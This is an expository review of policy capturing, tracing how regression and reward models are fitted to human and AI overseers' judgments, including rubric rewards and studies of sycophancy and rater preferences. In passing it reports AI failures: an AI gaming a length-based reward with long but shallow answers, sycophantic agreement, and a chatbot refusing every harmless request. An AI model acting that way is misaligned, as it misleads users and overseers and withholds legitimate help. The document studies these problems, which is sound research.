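So the clinicians did more than add up scores, and a weighted sum misdescribes their reasoning. But the average formula accounted for 58% of the variance in a clinician's ratings, and the scatter term contributed only about one percentage point of that. Leaving it out lowers the formula's correlation with the ratings by less than .01. In 1968 Hoffman and two colleagues had found something similar among radiologists judging whether stomach ulcers were malignant. The radiologists often let the meaning of one sign depend on another, but this had little influence on their judgments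 overall.

Even Ganzach's significant scatter term is consistent with more than one way of judging. A clinician might compare the scores with one another and concentrate on the worst, or she might judge each score separately but treat a very high one as much more serious than a moderately high one. Either habit would make the term positive. Ganzach preferred the first explanation because it was simpler and fitted other research. That is a reasonable argument, but the ratings alone can't show which explanation is correct. He also could not tell whether the clinicians were right to judge this way. The scatter term did not significantly improve predictions of the patients' diagnoses, but the test had less than a 10% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed.

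### Can judges recognise their own policies?

Later researchers repeated Hoffman's comparison of stated and fitted weights and often treated a mismatch as a sign that judges lack insight into themselves. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, gave student judges the easier task of picking out their own fitted policy from a set that included other people's. Many could do this, so it seems that people can know their policy well enough to recognise it without being able to state its weights.

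Doctors found it harder to recognise their own policies. In the first study in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. If a doctor can't pick out her own stated policy, her failure to recognise the fitted one is poor evidence that the fitted one is wrong.

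Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare the policy a researcher infers from judgments with the judge's own description of it, and that both are imperfect reconstructions. If the stated and fitted weights each correlate .80 with the weights the judge really uses, and their errors are unrelated, the two sets of weights will correlate only .64 with each other. The form of the question can add to the mismatch. For example, an overseer whose standard for errors depends on whether there is a source can't say so if she can only divide 100 points among the cues.

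More recent work tries to reduce the error on both sides. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, object that the classic studies often required over 100 judgments, which could tire people and change the policy being captured by pushing them towards simpler strategies than they normally use. Their participants made 14 choices, each among three homes described by six attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The statistical model allowed for preferences that rise and then fall, such as a liking for medium-sized homes.

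People whose stated weights closely matched their estimated weights tended to show a close match again when they repeated the task a day or two later. In a further study, people who knew their weights better were also more satisfied with their choices. This suggests that some people know their own policies better than others, so a developer should not dismiss overseers' explanations just because they sometimes disagree with a regression.

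### Twenty people explain who should get a kidney

The simulated kidney judges followed rules that real people gave in interviews. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the US public which features of a patient should matter. Each participant then chose between two patients in three comparisons and explained the choices. Everyone saw the same two of these comparisons, which the researchers selected because people in an earlier study often changed their answers when asked again.

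Half of the participants used thresholds or treated a feature in some other non-linear way. One considered only whether a patient had any dependents, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. Several considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, after the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. When a choice was hard, some participants decided by a single important feature and others gave each patient points. Four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while discussing it.

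Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions, but some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. The participant who ignored the number of dependents does break a linear rule, although an analyst who had heard the explanation could make a weighted sum work by coding dependents as yes or no. The same participant set aside waiting time in one comparison because the patients differed by only two years. Another said waiting time counted for more in one comparison because the patients were closer on everything else. A formula with fixed weights would produce the same behavior in both cases, since a small difference adds few points and any remaining difference decides the result when the others are close to zero.

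Many participants also chose feature weighting as the best description of their strategy, though they could say only which weights were larger. The researchers caution that participants often confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

The interviews are most useful where different reasons lead to the same choice. Some participants counted heavy drinking or smoking against a patient because it suggested the patient would not look after the new kidney. Others did so because they held patients responsible for past conduct. A regression might give these habits the same negative weight for both groups. The groups would disagree about a patient who had stopped drinking for good, but a data set with no such patients could not show that disagreement.

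Interviews have the opposite weakness. Three choices per person are far too few to test whether the explanations predict what people do, and Keswani and colleagues note that participants may have relied on considerations they never mentioned. Cousins and colleagues had more choices to work with. In their model of one real participant, years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression didn't find this rule, but it predicted 76% of that person's choices and the new model predicted 78%, a difference well within the variation between test runs. Across all participants, both methods predicted 90% of choices in one study, and in the other they predicted 89% and 90%. The new model's rules may be closer to how these people think, but its accuracy can't show that. The researchers could check the learned rules against the true ones only for simulated judges, so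 they would need other evidence for real people.

### Telling mimicry from shared reasoning

A formula that predicts an overseer's scores well may not represent her reasons. Checking it against more answers of the same kind is a weak test, because a formula that uses length in place of thoroughness will also pass. Answers on which two plausible formulas disagree are more informative. These may be a small share of ordinary answers, so it is better to search for them than to wait for them to turn up.

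Changing one cue at a time is a stronger test. If the developer pads an answer with empty sentences and the overseer's score stays the same, length was a proxy for something else. If adding a source to an error-free answer makes no difference, the formula's 10 points for a source are only an average across answers. Describing the same patient with and without a lasting recovery would likewise separate the two objections to drinking. Altered answers can look artificial, as Brunswik would have warned, so they should be answers the AI might plausibly produce.

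An overseer's stated reasons can help the developer decide what to change, and they may reveal a cue that nobody had thought to code. The developer should treat these reasons as predictions by writing down the overseer's rule before the overseer scores the next batch, then comparing how well the rule and the fitted formula predict those scores. The comparison shouldn't assume that everyone adds up weighted cues. Morris, Carlson and colleagues allow for different strategies in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They use computational models to infer a person's decision process from their choices, then compare it with the process the person reports.

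Process traces, such as response times and think-aloud reports, can separate models that give identical scores. Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020), in *A framework for building cognitive process models*, argue that a process model must specify how the mind transforms information and predict more than behaviour. The source-first overseer should look for a source before she checks the facts, and might well check more carefully when she finds none. A regression doesn't predict either. Lafond and colleagues found some evidence of this kind in the air-defence exercise, where people with more complex decision trees had different response times from people with simpler ones. However, careful people might respond more slowly and make finer distinctions whether or not they think in anything like a tree. Thinking aloud may also change how an overseer judges.

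A model that passed all these tests would still describe the overseer's reasoning only at the level of detail the developer had tested. Predicting her scores is enough for many jobs, such as ranking a large batch of ordinary answers, filling in missing ratings or choosing which answers she should read herself, provided that the answers resemble those used for fitting and she continues to score a sample of them. Cousins and colleagues likewise think accurate prediction may suffice for online recommendations, but they want faithful models in healthcare and sentencing, where people expect reasons, and in areas such as kidney allocation, where there is no correct answer to check the predictions against. One interviewee in Keswani and colleagues' study worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might set different priorities.

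Mimicry is also not enough when the answers are going to change. If a developer trains an AI to score well on the formula, the AI may learn to write long answers that aren't thorough, and the formula will stop working because it relied on length and thoroughness going together. Nor is mimicry enough when the developer wants to correct the overseer or edit her policy. If the weight on length stands for thoroughness, telling her to ignore length will change nothing, and deleting the weight will make the formula worse at finding thorough answers.

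## How are the judgments of AI's overseers turned into explicit models?

AI developers already fit models to overseers' judgments on a large scale, although they seldom call it policy capturing. They usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model is fitted to overseers' choices between answers, and the AI system then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a captured policy, but it learns its own cues instead of taking them from an analyst's list.

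### From choices to weights

An overseer who only picks the better of two answers gives no score for a regression to predict. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a strength p, which is a positive number, and the chance that a judge prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = p_a / (p_a + p_b)

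If answer a is three times as strong as answer b, the judge should pick it three times out of four. We can write each strength as eᵘ, where the utility u can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of answer a then gives

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_a − u_b)) = σ(u_a − u_b)

where σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a number into a probability.

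The link to policy capturing appears once utility is a weighted sum of cues. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, write this as u = θ·φ(answer). Here φ is the list of the answer's cues, θ is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each cue by its weight and adding up the results. The difference between two utilities is then the weighted sum of the differences between the cues, so

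P(a over b) = σ( θ·(φ(a) − φ(b)) )

This is a logistic regression on cue differences, with no constant.

The overseer's formula subtracted 12 points for each error, added 10 for a source and subtracted 2 for every hundred words. Dividing these weights by ten suits them to the logistic scale. An answer with one error, a source and 400 words then has a utility of −1.2 + 1.0 − 0.8 = −1.0, and an answer with no errors, no source and 300 words has a utility of −0.6. The first utility minus the second is −0.4, and σ(−0.4) is .40, so the model predicts a 40% chance that she will prefer the answer with the source.

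Training adjusts the weights to make the overseers' choices as probable as possible under the model. The loss for each pair is −log σ(u_chosen − u_rejected), which is small when the model gave the overseer's choice a high probability. In the example, the loss is .51 if the overseer picks the answer without a source and .91 if she picks the other.

Adding the same number to every utility does not change these probabilities, so a reward model can rank answers, but its scores have no natural zero. A developer who wants to release every answer above some level of quality has to find that level separately. If the overseer chooses more erratically, all her weights shrink towards zero, as standardised weights do in an ordinary regression.

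In a typical reward model, a language model produces the cues by converting the prompt and answer into a list of thousands of numbers, called the hidden state. A small final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, as a captured policy does. Training usually adjusts the language model as well as the final layer, so the network learns the cues and the weights together.

Learned cues can include ones an analyst would have left out, such as tone or whether the answer addresses the question. But nobody knows what the numbers in the hidden state stand for, so the weights on them can't be interpreted. The weights may not even show which parts of the network matter. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) used the final layer's weights to estimate how much each component contributed to the scores of about 695 pairs of answers, then compared these estimates with the components' causal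 importance. The average rank correlation was −.26 in one reward model and −.03 in another.

ArmoRM, the model with the −.03 correlation, is a multi-objective reward model. It predicts separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, then combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. A developer can read those ratings, but the network that produces them is as opaque as any other.

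### Language models that code the cues

The older way of capturing a policy requires a person to code every cue in every case, which is impractical for millions of AI answers. Language models can now do the coding. In the most direct version, described in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023), the developer writes a list of features, a language model scores each answer on one feature at a time, and a logistic regression combines the scores to predict which answers people preferred. Psychologists were using the same method in the 1960s, apart from the automatic coding.

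In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a similar formula to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse requests. They broke the company's instructions into yes-or-no propositions about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The formula's cues were these probabilities and the probability that the answer belonged to a class such as "ideal" or "unacceptable". It used 18 to 23 cues, depending on whether the chatbot should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy.

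The weighted sum of these cues is added to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ... + wₙφₙ

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers of known types for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these were one perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one answer containing the forbidden material. Their written rules ranked the four. For every pair in which answer a should beat answer b, the loss was

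max(0, 1 + total reward of b − total reward of a)

If a perfect refusal has a reward of 2.0 and a judgmental one has 1.4, the loss is 0.4. The loss reaches zero once the perfect refusal's reward is at least 1 point higher. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of response were enough.

These weights were not derived from any overseer's preferences. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand, but only to check and improve the language model's verdicts on the propositions. The developers decide on the ranking they want and the regression finds weights that produce it, so the method is closer to Ward's policy specifying than to policy capturing. This protects the reward from raters' mistakes. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some raters had favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another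 country. But if the written rules are mistaken, the developers have no overseers' judgments that could reveal the mistake.

In a human evaluation, the chatbot trained with these rules avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and needless refusals 97.0% of the time. A chatbot trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7%. On F1, which combines the two measures and penalises imbalance between them, the first chatbot scored 97.1 and the second 91.7. The comparison may be unfair to human ratings in general. Mu and colleagues found that their first set of ratings contained too few examples of bad refusals, so the chatbot trained on it refused every harmless request in the test. They repaired the data, but the chatbot still refused too often.

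### Rubrics as rewards

In 2025 and 2026 developers extended this approach from refusals to tasks of all kinds. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning had worked well where a program could check the answer, as in mathematics, and rubrics offered something close to such a check for other tasks. In one of his examples, a user asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric's hard rules require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles include clear and engaging writing.

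A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually

score = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + wₙzₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₙ)

where each z is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the criteria worth 5 and 2 scores .70. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses a version in which a criterion can instead subtract its weight when the answer fails it, which suits common mistakes. It also tests whether the language model keeps giving credit for a criterion after someone has deleted the evidence that the criterion requires.

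Verdicts on each criterion in a rubric contain more information than a choice between two answers. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer can work out from these verdicts which answer the rubric prefers. The developer can't recover the verdicts from the preference alone, because it doesn't show whether the better answer won on its conclusion or its reasoning.

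A rubric has the form of a captured policy, but its weights usually come from someone's instructions. Often a language model writes both the criteria and the weights for each prompt. Under one of the instructions that Lambert reproduces, the model gives desirable features 1 to 5 points and pitfalls −1 or −2. The choice of weights may matter little, as Dawes would have expected. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compares weights that a language model chose for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. The fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness differed by no more than a point.

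Other researchers estimate the weights from the verdicts themselves. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing, where some exam questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others do. In its standard form, the chance that an answer of quality q meets criterion k is

P(met) = σ( aₖ(q − dₖ) )

where dₖ is the criterion's difficulty and aₖ is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The best estimate of quality then depends on a weighted sum of the criteria met, with the a's as weights. A small language model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher across four benchmarks than one trained with a standard method. However, the approach assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality. A safety criterion that had little to do with the others would get a small weight,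 however much overseers cared about it.

Some rubrics draw on overseers' choices. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a language model proposes criteria that might explain why people preferred one output to another. A separate check discards any criterion that still fails to support the original preference after several revisions, and the language model merges the rest into a single rubric. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics, rewarding it when its rubric gives a higher score to the reply that people preferred. The training also rewards it for ordering the weights correctly but ignores their exact values, which is sensible because much of a formula's ranking depends only on the signs and order of its weights.

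### A reward with 89 readable weights

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to capturing a full policy for a modern chatbot. It starts with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its AI should behave, and uses a language model to turn it into 329 criteria. Each criterion covers one behaviour, and a higher score always means more of it. For example, overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback are two criteria instead of opposite ends of one scale. This solves the same problem as splitting a job candidate's publications into two yes-or-no cues.

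Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is hard to code because a chatbot may agree with a user who is right. The researchers therefore removed the user's opinion from the prompt, generated new answers and scored how much their substance changed.

Many of the 329 criteria hardly varied in the experiments, so Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights to only 89 of them. The resulting formula predicts rankings of candidate answers. The model that was about to be trained made those rankings after being told to follow the constitution, so the weights describe an AI rater's policy rather than a person's.

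Gaebler and colleagues then edited the weights. After each change, they scored several candidate answers to every prompt and trained the model on the highest-scoring one. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones made its answers more conservative, even on political topics left out of the training. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the model more helpful but more harmful, because the test used requests where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

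Editing the weights could also correct errors. For Gemma, one of the three models in the study, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution opposes sycophancy. Because the weight was labelled, the researchers could see the error and replace the weight with a penalty. The trained models' ratings of a poem or an argument then depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it. In another version, the researchers fixed the sign of nearly every weight in advance and used the rankings only to set its size. Dawes proposed a similar method, in which people choose the direction of each cue.

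Using a short list of cues can also keep a model from learning a bias that nobody has noticed. Gaebler and colleagues deliberately corrupted some preference labels so that they favoured stereotyped job recommendations for men and women. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the AI, but the readable formula mostly did not. It had a criterion for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender benefited, so it could barely represent the stereotype. For the same reason, a formula like this would miss a legitimate standard that nobody had listed.

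Fitting weights can work better than describing standards in words. *JudgeProfile* (2026) has language models rate answers on 87 attributes, then fits weights to those ratings to match the preferences in a reference dataset. One small model chose the preferred answer 63.8% of the time when judging as usual and 66.8% when its prompt listed six attributes to consider. Reweighting its ratings of the same six attributes raised this to 68.6%, and using twelve attributes raised it to 69.2%.

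### Combining several judges

Developers often have a large language model, called an LLM judge, evaluate answers directly. These judges have their own quirks, so in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten, each instructed to rate one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. They then used the ten scores as cues to predict an overall rating.

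Those ratings came from a language model, not from people, despite the paper's title. The language model played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and each of the 2,000 answers was rated by one character picked at random. Sprejer and colleagues fitted their models to 80% of the answers and tested them on the rest.

| Model of the simulated raters | R² on new answers |
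|---|---|
| Best single judge | .353 |
| Average of the ten judges | .498 |
| Linear regression | .544 |
| Additive curves | .575 |
| Neural network | .578 |

The additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so an increase in truthfulness from 2 to 4 can add more to the prediction than an increase from 8 to 10. A developer can plot and read the ten curves. The model can't let the effect of one quality depend on another. The neural network can, but it gained only .003, which is far too little to be meaningful with about 400 test answers. The linear figure may also understate how well a weighted sum can predict, because the description suggests that the regression used the average of the ten scores, or a single judge's score, instead of giving each judge its own weight.

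R² was only .58 partly because many of the ratings were unpredictable. The child and the professor would rate the same answer differently, and no formula could predict which of them had been picked. When the researchers averaged all 14 characters' ratings of each answer, R² rose to .695 for the additive model and .690 for the neural network.

They also corrupted the training ratings. R² stayed above .50 when 30% of the raters had random noise added to their scores, but fell below .40 when half of the raters avoided extreme scores. As usual, the regression averaged out noise and learned bias, although R² also falls with errors in the level and spread of the scores, which would not affect a ranking.

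An even simpler model corrects a single LLM judge. van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, took up to 100 answers that people had already labelled and fitted a linear map from the judge's labels to theirs:

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

Each row of Z has a 1 in the column for the label the LLM judge gave and 0 elsewhere, and Y encodes the human labels in the same way. λ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The algebra then reduces to counting. For each label the judge can give, W holds the share of cases in which people gave each human label, and the method picks the most common human label. In one medical task, the judges kept answering "non-serious" where a nurse had answered "not medical". Translating "non-serious" into "not medical" raised agreement from 6–11% to 68–80%.

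Across 29 tasks and three LLM judges, van den Burg and colleagues report an average improvement in agreement of 142%. Most of that average comes from a few tasks where agreement started very low. For Claude 3 Sonnet, two tasks account for about 103 of the 117 percentage points of average relative improvement, and the median gain was about 5 percentage points of accuracy. In some tasks, all three judges ended up with nearly the same accuracy, which would happen if the map mostly returned the most common human label. This kind of calibration corrects how a judge uses the scale, but it can't separate two answers that the judge gave the same label.

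### When a weighted sum has the wrong shape

Most of these methods assume that overseers add up their scores on the criteria. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) assumes only that raising the score on one criterion never lowers the overall score if the others stay the same. A rule with this property, called isotonic, can include thresholds, vetoes and any interaction between criteria that meets the condition.

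They prove that a weighted sum can fit some isotonic rules very badly. If a weighted sum ranks an answer with accuracy 1 and clarity 2 above one with accuracy 2 and clarity 1, it must give clarity more weight. It then has to rank accuracy 2 and clarity 3 above accuracy 3 and clarity 2, even if the overseer's preference reverses among better answers. For some rules the error remains large however much data the analyst collects, and adding curves and products of criteria doesn't remove it. Fitted weights also depend on the mix of answers, so they can misstate which criterion matters more. Suppose an overseer approves answers only if they are both accurate and clear, and judges 60 answers:

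| Type of answer | Number | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accurate nor clear | 10 | 0 |
| Accurate only | 30 | 0 |
| Clear only | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Her rule treats accuracy and clarity identically, but a linear regression gives accuracy a weight of .4 and clarity a weight of .6, only because more of the answers were accurate but unclear than clear but inaccurate. Kitch and Shah show that an unbalanced sample can even reverse the criteria's order of importance.

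These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how often they occur. Dawes called such rules conditionally monotone and thought that weighted sums do well on them. The proofs need not contradict him, because they cover every isotonic rule and he was describing the ones he thought people commonly use.

The method that Kitch and Shah propose lets the data decide. It looks for an isotonic function f and a linear function g that together minimise

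average of (f(x) − y)² + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))²

where x is the set of criterion scores and y is the overall score. The first part measures how badly f fits the evaluations, and the second measures how far f departs from a weighted sum. If λ is zero, f can take any isotonic shape. As λ grows, f has to move closer to a straight line. The researchers fit the model to three-quarters of the evaluations with many values of λ, keep the value that best predicts the remaining quarter, and refit to all the data.

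The isotonic part merges results that are out of order. Suppose that answers with clarity scores of 1, 2 and 3 receive average ratings of 40, 55 and 51, with equal numbers of each. Higher clarity should not lower the rating, so the fit replaces both 55 and 51 with their average, 53. For a combination of scores that nobody has rated, the method takes the midpoint between the highest rating among combinations below it and the lowest rating among those above it.

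This flexibility requires more data as the number of criteria grows. The guaranteed bound on the error falls roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of evaluations and d is the number of criteria. Halving the bound takes about eight times as many evaluations with three criteria and 64 times as many with six. The method would therefore suit a developer with a few criteria and thousands of ratings much better than one with 89 criteria, the number in Gaebler and colleagues' formula.

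Kitch and Shah used over 330,000 Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2019 that rated six aspects of a stay. Their method lowered the squared error in predicting the overall rating from .245 with linear regression to .217, or about 12%. Most of the remaining error was disagreement among guests that no isotonic function could predict. Without that disagreement, the error fell from .041 to .013. Linear regression was therefore nearly as good at predicting a guest's rating but much worse at describing how guests as a group combine the six aspects.

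Reviewers for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, scored papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, and their overall ratings also departed from a weighted sum of those scores. The value of λ that forced a linear formula predicted new reviews worse than any other value. One more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating of a weak paper and 1.2 to that of a strong one. A developer whose overseers judge this way would misjudge the best answers by using fixed weights, and those answers matter most when choosing one to release.

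### Weights that people can correct

In these designs, the analyst reads the weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues put the weights into words so that the person being modelled can correct them. Given pairs of options, such as two films or two ways of handling a moral dilemma, a language model lists reasons for choosing each one. It then condenses the reasons into ten or fifteen named dimensions, such as emotional depth and action for films, and scores the options on each dimension by comparing them. Each option is represented by 4,096 numbers, and a regression finds the direction in this space that best predicts the scores on each dimension. With ten dimensions, a person's preference model needs ten weights instead of 4,096.

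After each choice, the program shows the person what it has inferred about three of the dimensions. In one version of the experiment, people kept or removed each inference. In another, they could change it to any of five levels, from wanting to skip films of that kind to loving them. The program averages these responses into a set of provisional weights θ̄ and fits the final weights θ by minimising

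choice loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The choice loss is the same one used for a reward model, summed over the person's choices. The λ term keeps the weights small, and the μ term pulls them towards what the person said about them.

About 450 people each made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas, and another 449 did the same with films, which gives only two choices per weight. Named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, but random directions are a weak baseline. Compared with the ten directions that capture the most variation among the options, named dimensions predicted choices better for dilemmas and about as well for films.

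Corrections improved prediction further in three of the four tests. Keeping or removing inferences added 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing for films, while choosing a level added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. People still clearly preferred the corrected description of their tastes in the film test where prediction didn't improve. A developer who asks overseers to approve their own captured policies should therefore test whether the approved version predicts new choices.

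Wojtowicz and colleagues have not tested the method on people judging AI answers. They did find dimensions along which such answers vary, including conciseness, structure and clarity, but these captured only 6% of the variation, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. The low figure may matter less than it seems, because AI answers vary widely in topic, and an overseer may not care about most of those differences.

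### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

A readable model predicts almost as well as a neural network that uses the same cues. In Sprejer and colleagues' test, the linear model's R² was .034 lower than the neural network's, and the additive model's was practically the same. On the Tripadvisor data, linear functions lose somewhat more accuracy, but an isotonic function recovers most of it, and people can still plot it one criterion at a time.

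Replacing a network's learned cues with a list of named ones could reduce accuracy more, and there is less evidence about this. Gaebler and colleagues compared their formulas' rankings with those of leading neural reward models. On requests where helpfulness and harm conflict, the formulas fitted for two of the three AI models agreed with the neural reward models about as often as the neural reward models agreed with one another. The third formula agreed less often, and agreement was lower in the other experiments. These figures measure agreement between models, so they don't show which kind better predicts people's judgments.

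Using more cues seems to make the models more accurate. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found cues automatically and compared them with the handwritten list from the compositional preference models. With the same number of cues the two performed about equally, and with more cues the automatic method did better. But part of this accuracy comes from using a longer formula, and a formula with 50 cues is harder to read than one with five.

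Adding named cues can also improve a network's predictions. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on people's choices between chatbot answers. Using the text alone, none reached .74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing scores .50. The best model reached .84 after the researchers added four cues: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt. The combined model is only partly readable, because most of its information still comes from the network.

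Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, tried to make the learned cues themselves readable. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the hidden state as a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one answer. This makes it easier to tell what each feature responds to. A final layer then weights the features, and the resulting reward model did better than conventional ones at aligning language models. If that result holds up, a reward model can be made readable without losing accuracy, though someone still has to work out what each feature means and may get it wrong.

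Even a formula with named cues doesn't show how each cue is judged. A developer can see that correctness has a weight of 5, but a language model usually decides whether an answer is correct. The accuracy of these verdicts varies widely. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the largest model judged 94% of the propositions correctly and the smallest only 44%. Developers can at least check the verdicts one criterion at a time against a few hundred human labels, which they can't do with the numbers in a hidden state.

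## What have fitted models revealed about what overseers reward?

Researchers also fit readable models to overseers' choices to find out what the overseers have been rewarding. Across these studies, raters tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. They show a weaker preference for answers that agree with the user, and many other preferences reverse from one group of raters to another.

### Agreeing with the user

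The best-known study of this kind is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, who suspected that human ratings were teaching chatbots sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers hired by Anthropic had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's own beliefs. Each feature was +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did and 0 if neither did. The researchers used these values to predict the crowdworkers' choices with a logistic regression, fitted by a Bayesian method that keeps each weight close to zero unless the data support a different value. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out pairs, while a preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained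 on the same data, predicted about 72%.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer with the most influential feature would win only about 56% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger one when the researchers left out some of the data or features. Truthfulness also had a positive weight.

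This regression gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases. A language model gave each user claim a label such as valid, invalid or contested, then scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). The table shows the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment collects choices from paid annotators in five countries.

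| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and is often largest where agreement is appropriate. That is a fair description of HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, but voters on Chatbot Arena favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid, which is when a developer would want them to resist it. Their preference for agreement was also stronger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8), while in HH-RLHF it was weaker when the stakes were high (2.9, against 12.5 when they were low). Unlike the earlier regression, these figures don't control for other features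 of the answers, so some of the preference could be for other qualities of the more agreeable answers.

### Letting software find the features

A regression on listed features can't find a preference that nobody thought to list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses software to find the features. It converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then represents the difference with 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair.

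At this stage a feature is only a column of numbers. To name it, a language model reads five answer pairs with large values and describes what distinguishes the two answers. A second language model gets only that description and decides which answer fits it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these decisions correlate significantly with its values. They then fit a logistic regression for each feature, with the difference in word count as a second cue, so that they don't mistake a preference for longer answers for an effect of the feature.

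The method recovers much, but not all, of what a reward model learns from the same choices. Across seven datasets, the readable features had an average ROC-AUC of .672, compared with .766 for a reward model and .50 for guessing. Some annotators had also explained their choices in writing, and the method did not use these explanations. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

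The table gives some of the findings. The last column shows how much each feature changes an answer's predicted chance of winning, with length held constant. PRISM is a set of conversations about values and controversial topics.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
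| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |

When Chatbot Arena voters rejected a refusal, the refusal was often correct, and the answer they chose often contained unsafe material. Because the feature has a value for every pair, Movva and colleagues could find these pairs and reverse their labels. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in 8.9% of test cases, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After they reversed 1,000 labels, the figure rose to 46.2%, and performance on other tests hardly changed. So a readable model can be useful for diagnosis even if it is too inaccurate to replace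 the raters.

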